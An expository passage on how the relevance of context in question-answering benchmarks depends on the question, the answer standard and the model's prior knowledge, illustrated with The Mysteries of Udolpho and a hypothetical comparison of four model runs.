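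Relevance depends on the question. In *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, one sentence is relevant to where Valancourt lost his wealth, while many scenes are relevant to how Emily's opinion of him changes. Relevance also depends on the standard for a good answer, as the Blue Dolphin example shows, and on the reader, since a model that already knows where Ines Varga was born needs one passage fewer. Neither a novel nor a set of Wikipedia passages therefore has a single relevance score.

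For questions with short factual answers, a benchmark builder can measure much of context relevance by running the same model four times. Suppose it scores 5 percent without context, 90 percent with only the gold passages, 70 percent with the full context, and 40 percent with everything except the gold passages. The full context raises the score by 65 points, which measures how much the model needs it, while the text added to the gold passages lowers the score by 20 points. The last score is the most informative because it is 35 points above the no-context score, so the supposedly unneeded text must contain evidence that nobody labeled, or at least clues that make guessing easier.

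This procedure is much harder to apply to interpretive questions. Two careful readers might agree that Emily comes to distrust Valancourt but cite different scenes as evidence. Deleting one reader's scenes would leave the other's, but deleting every scene that bears on the subject would remove much of the novel.
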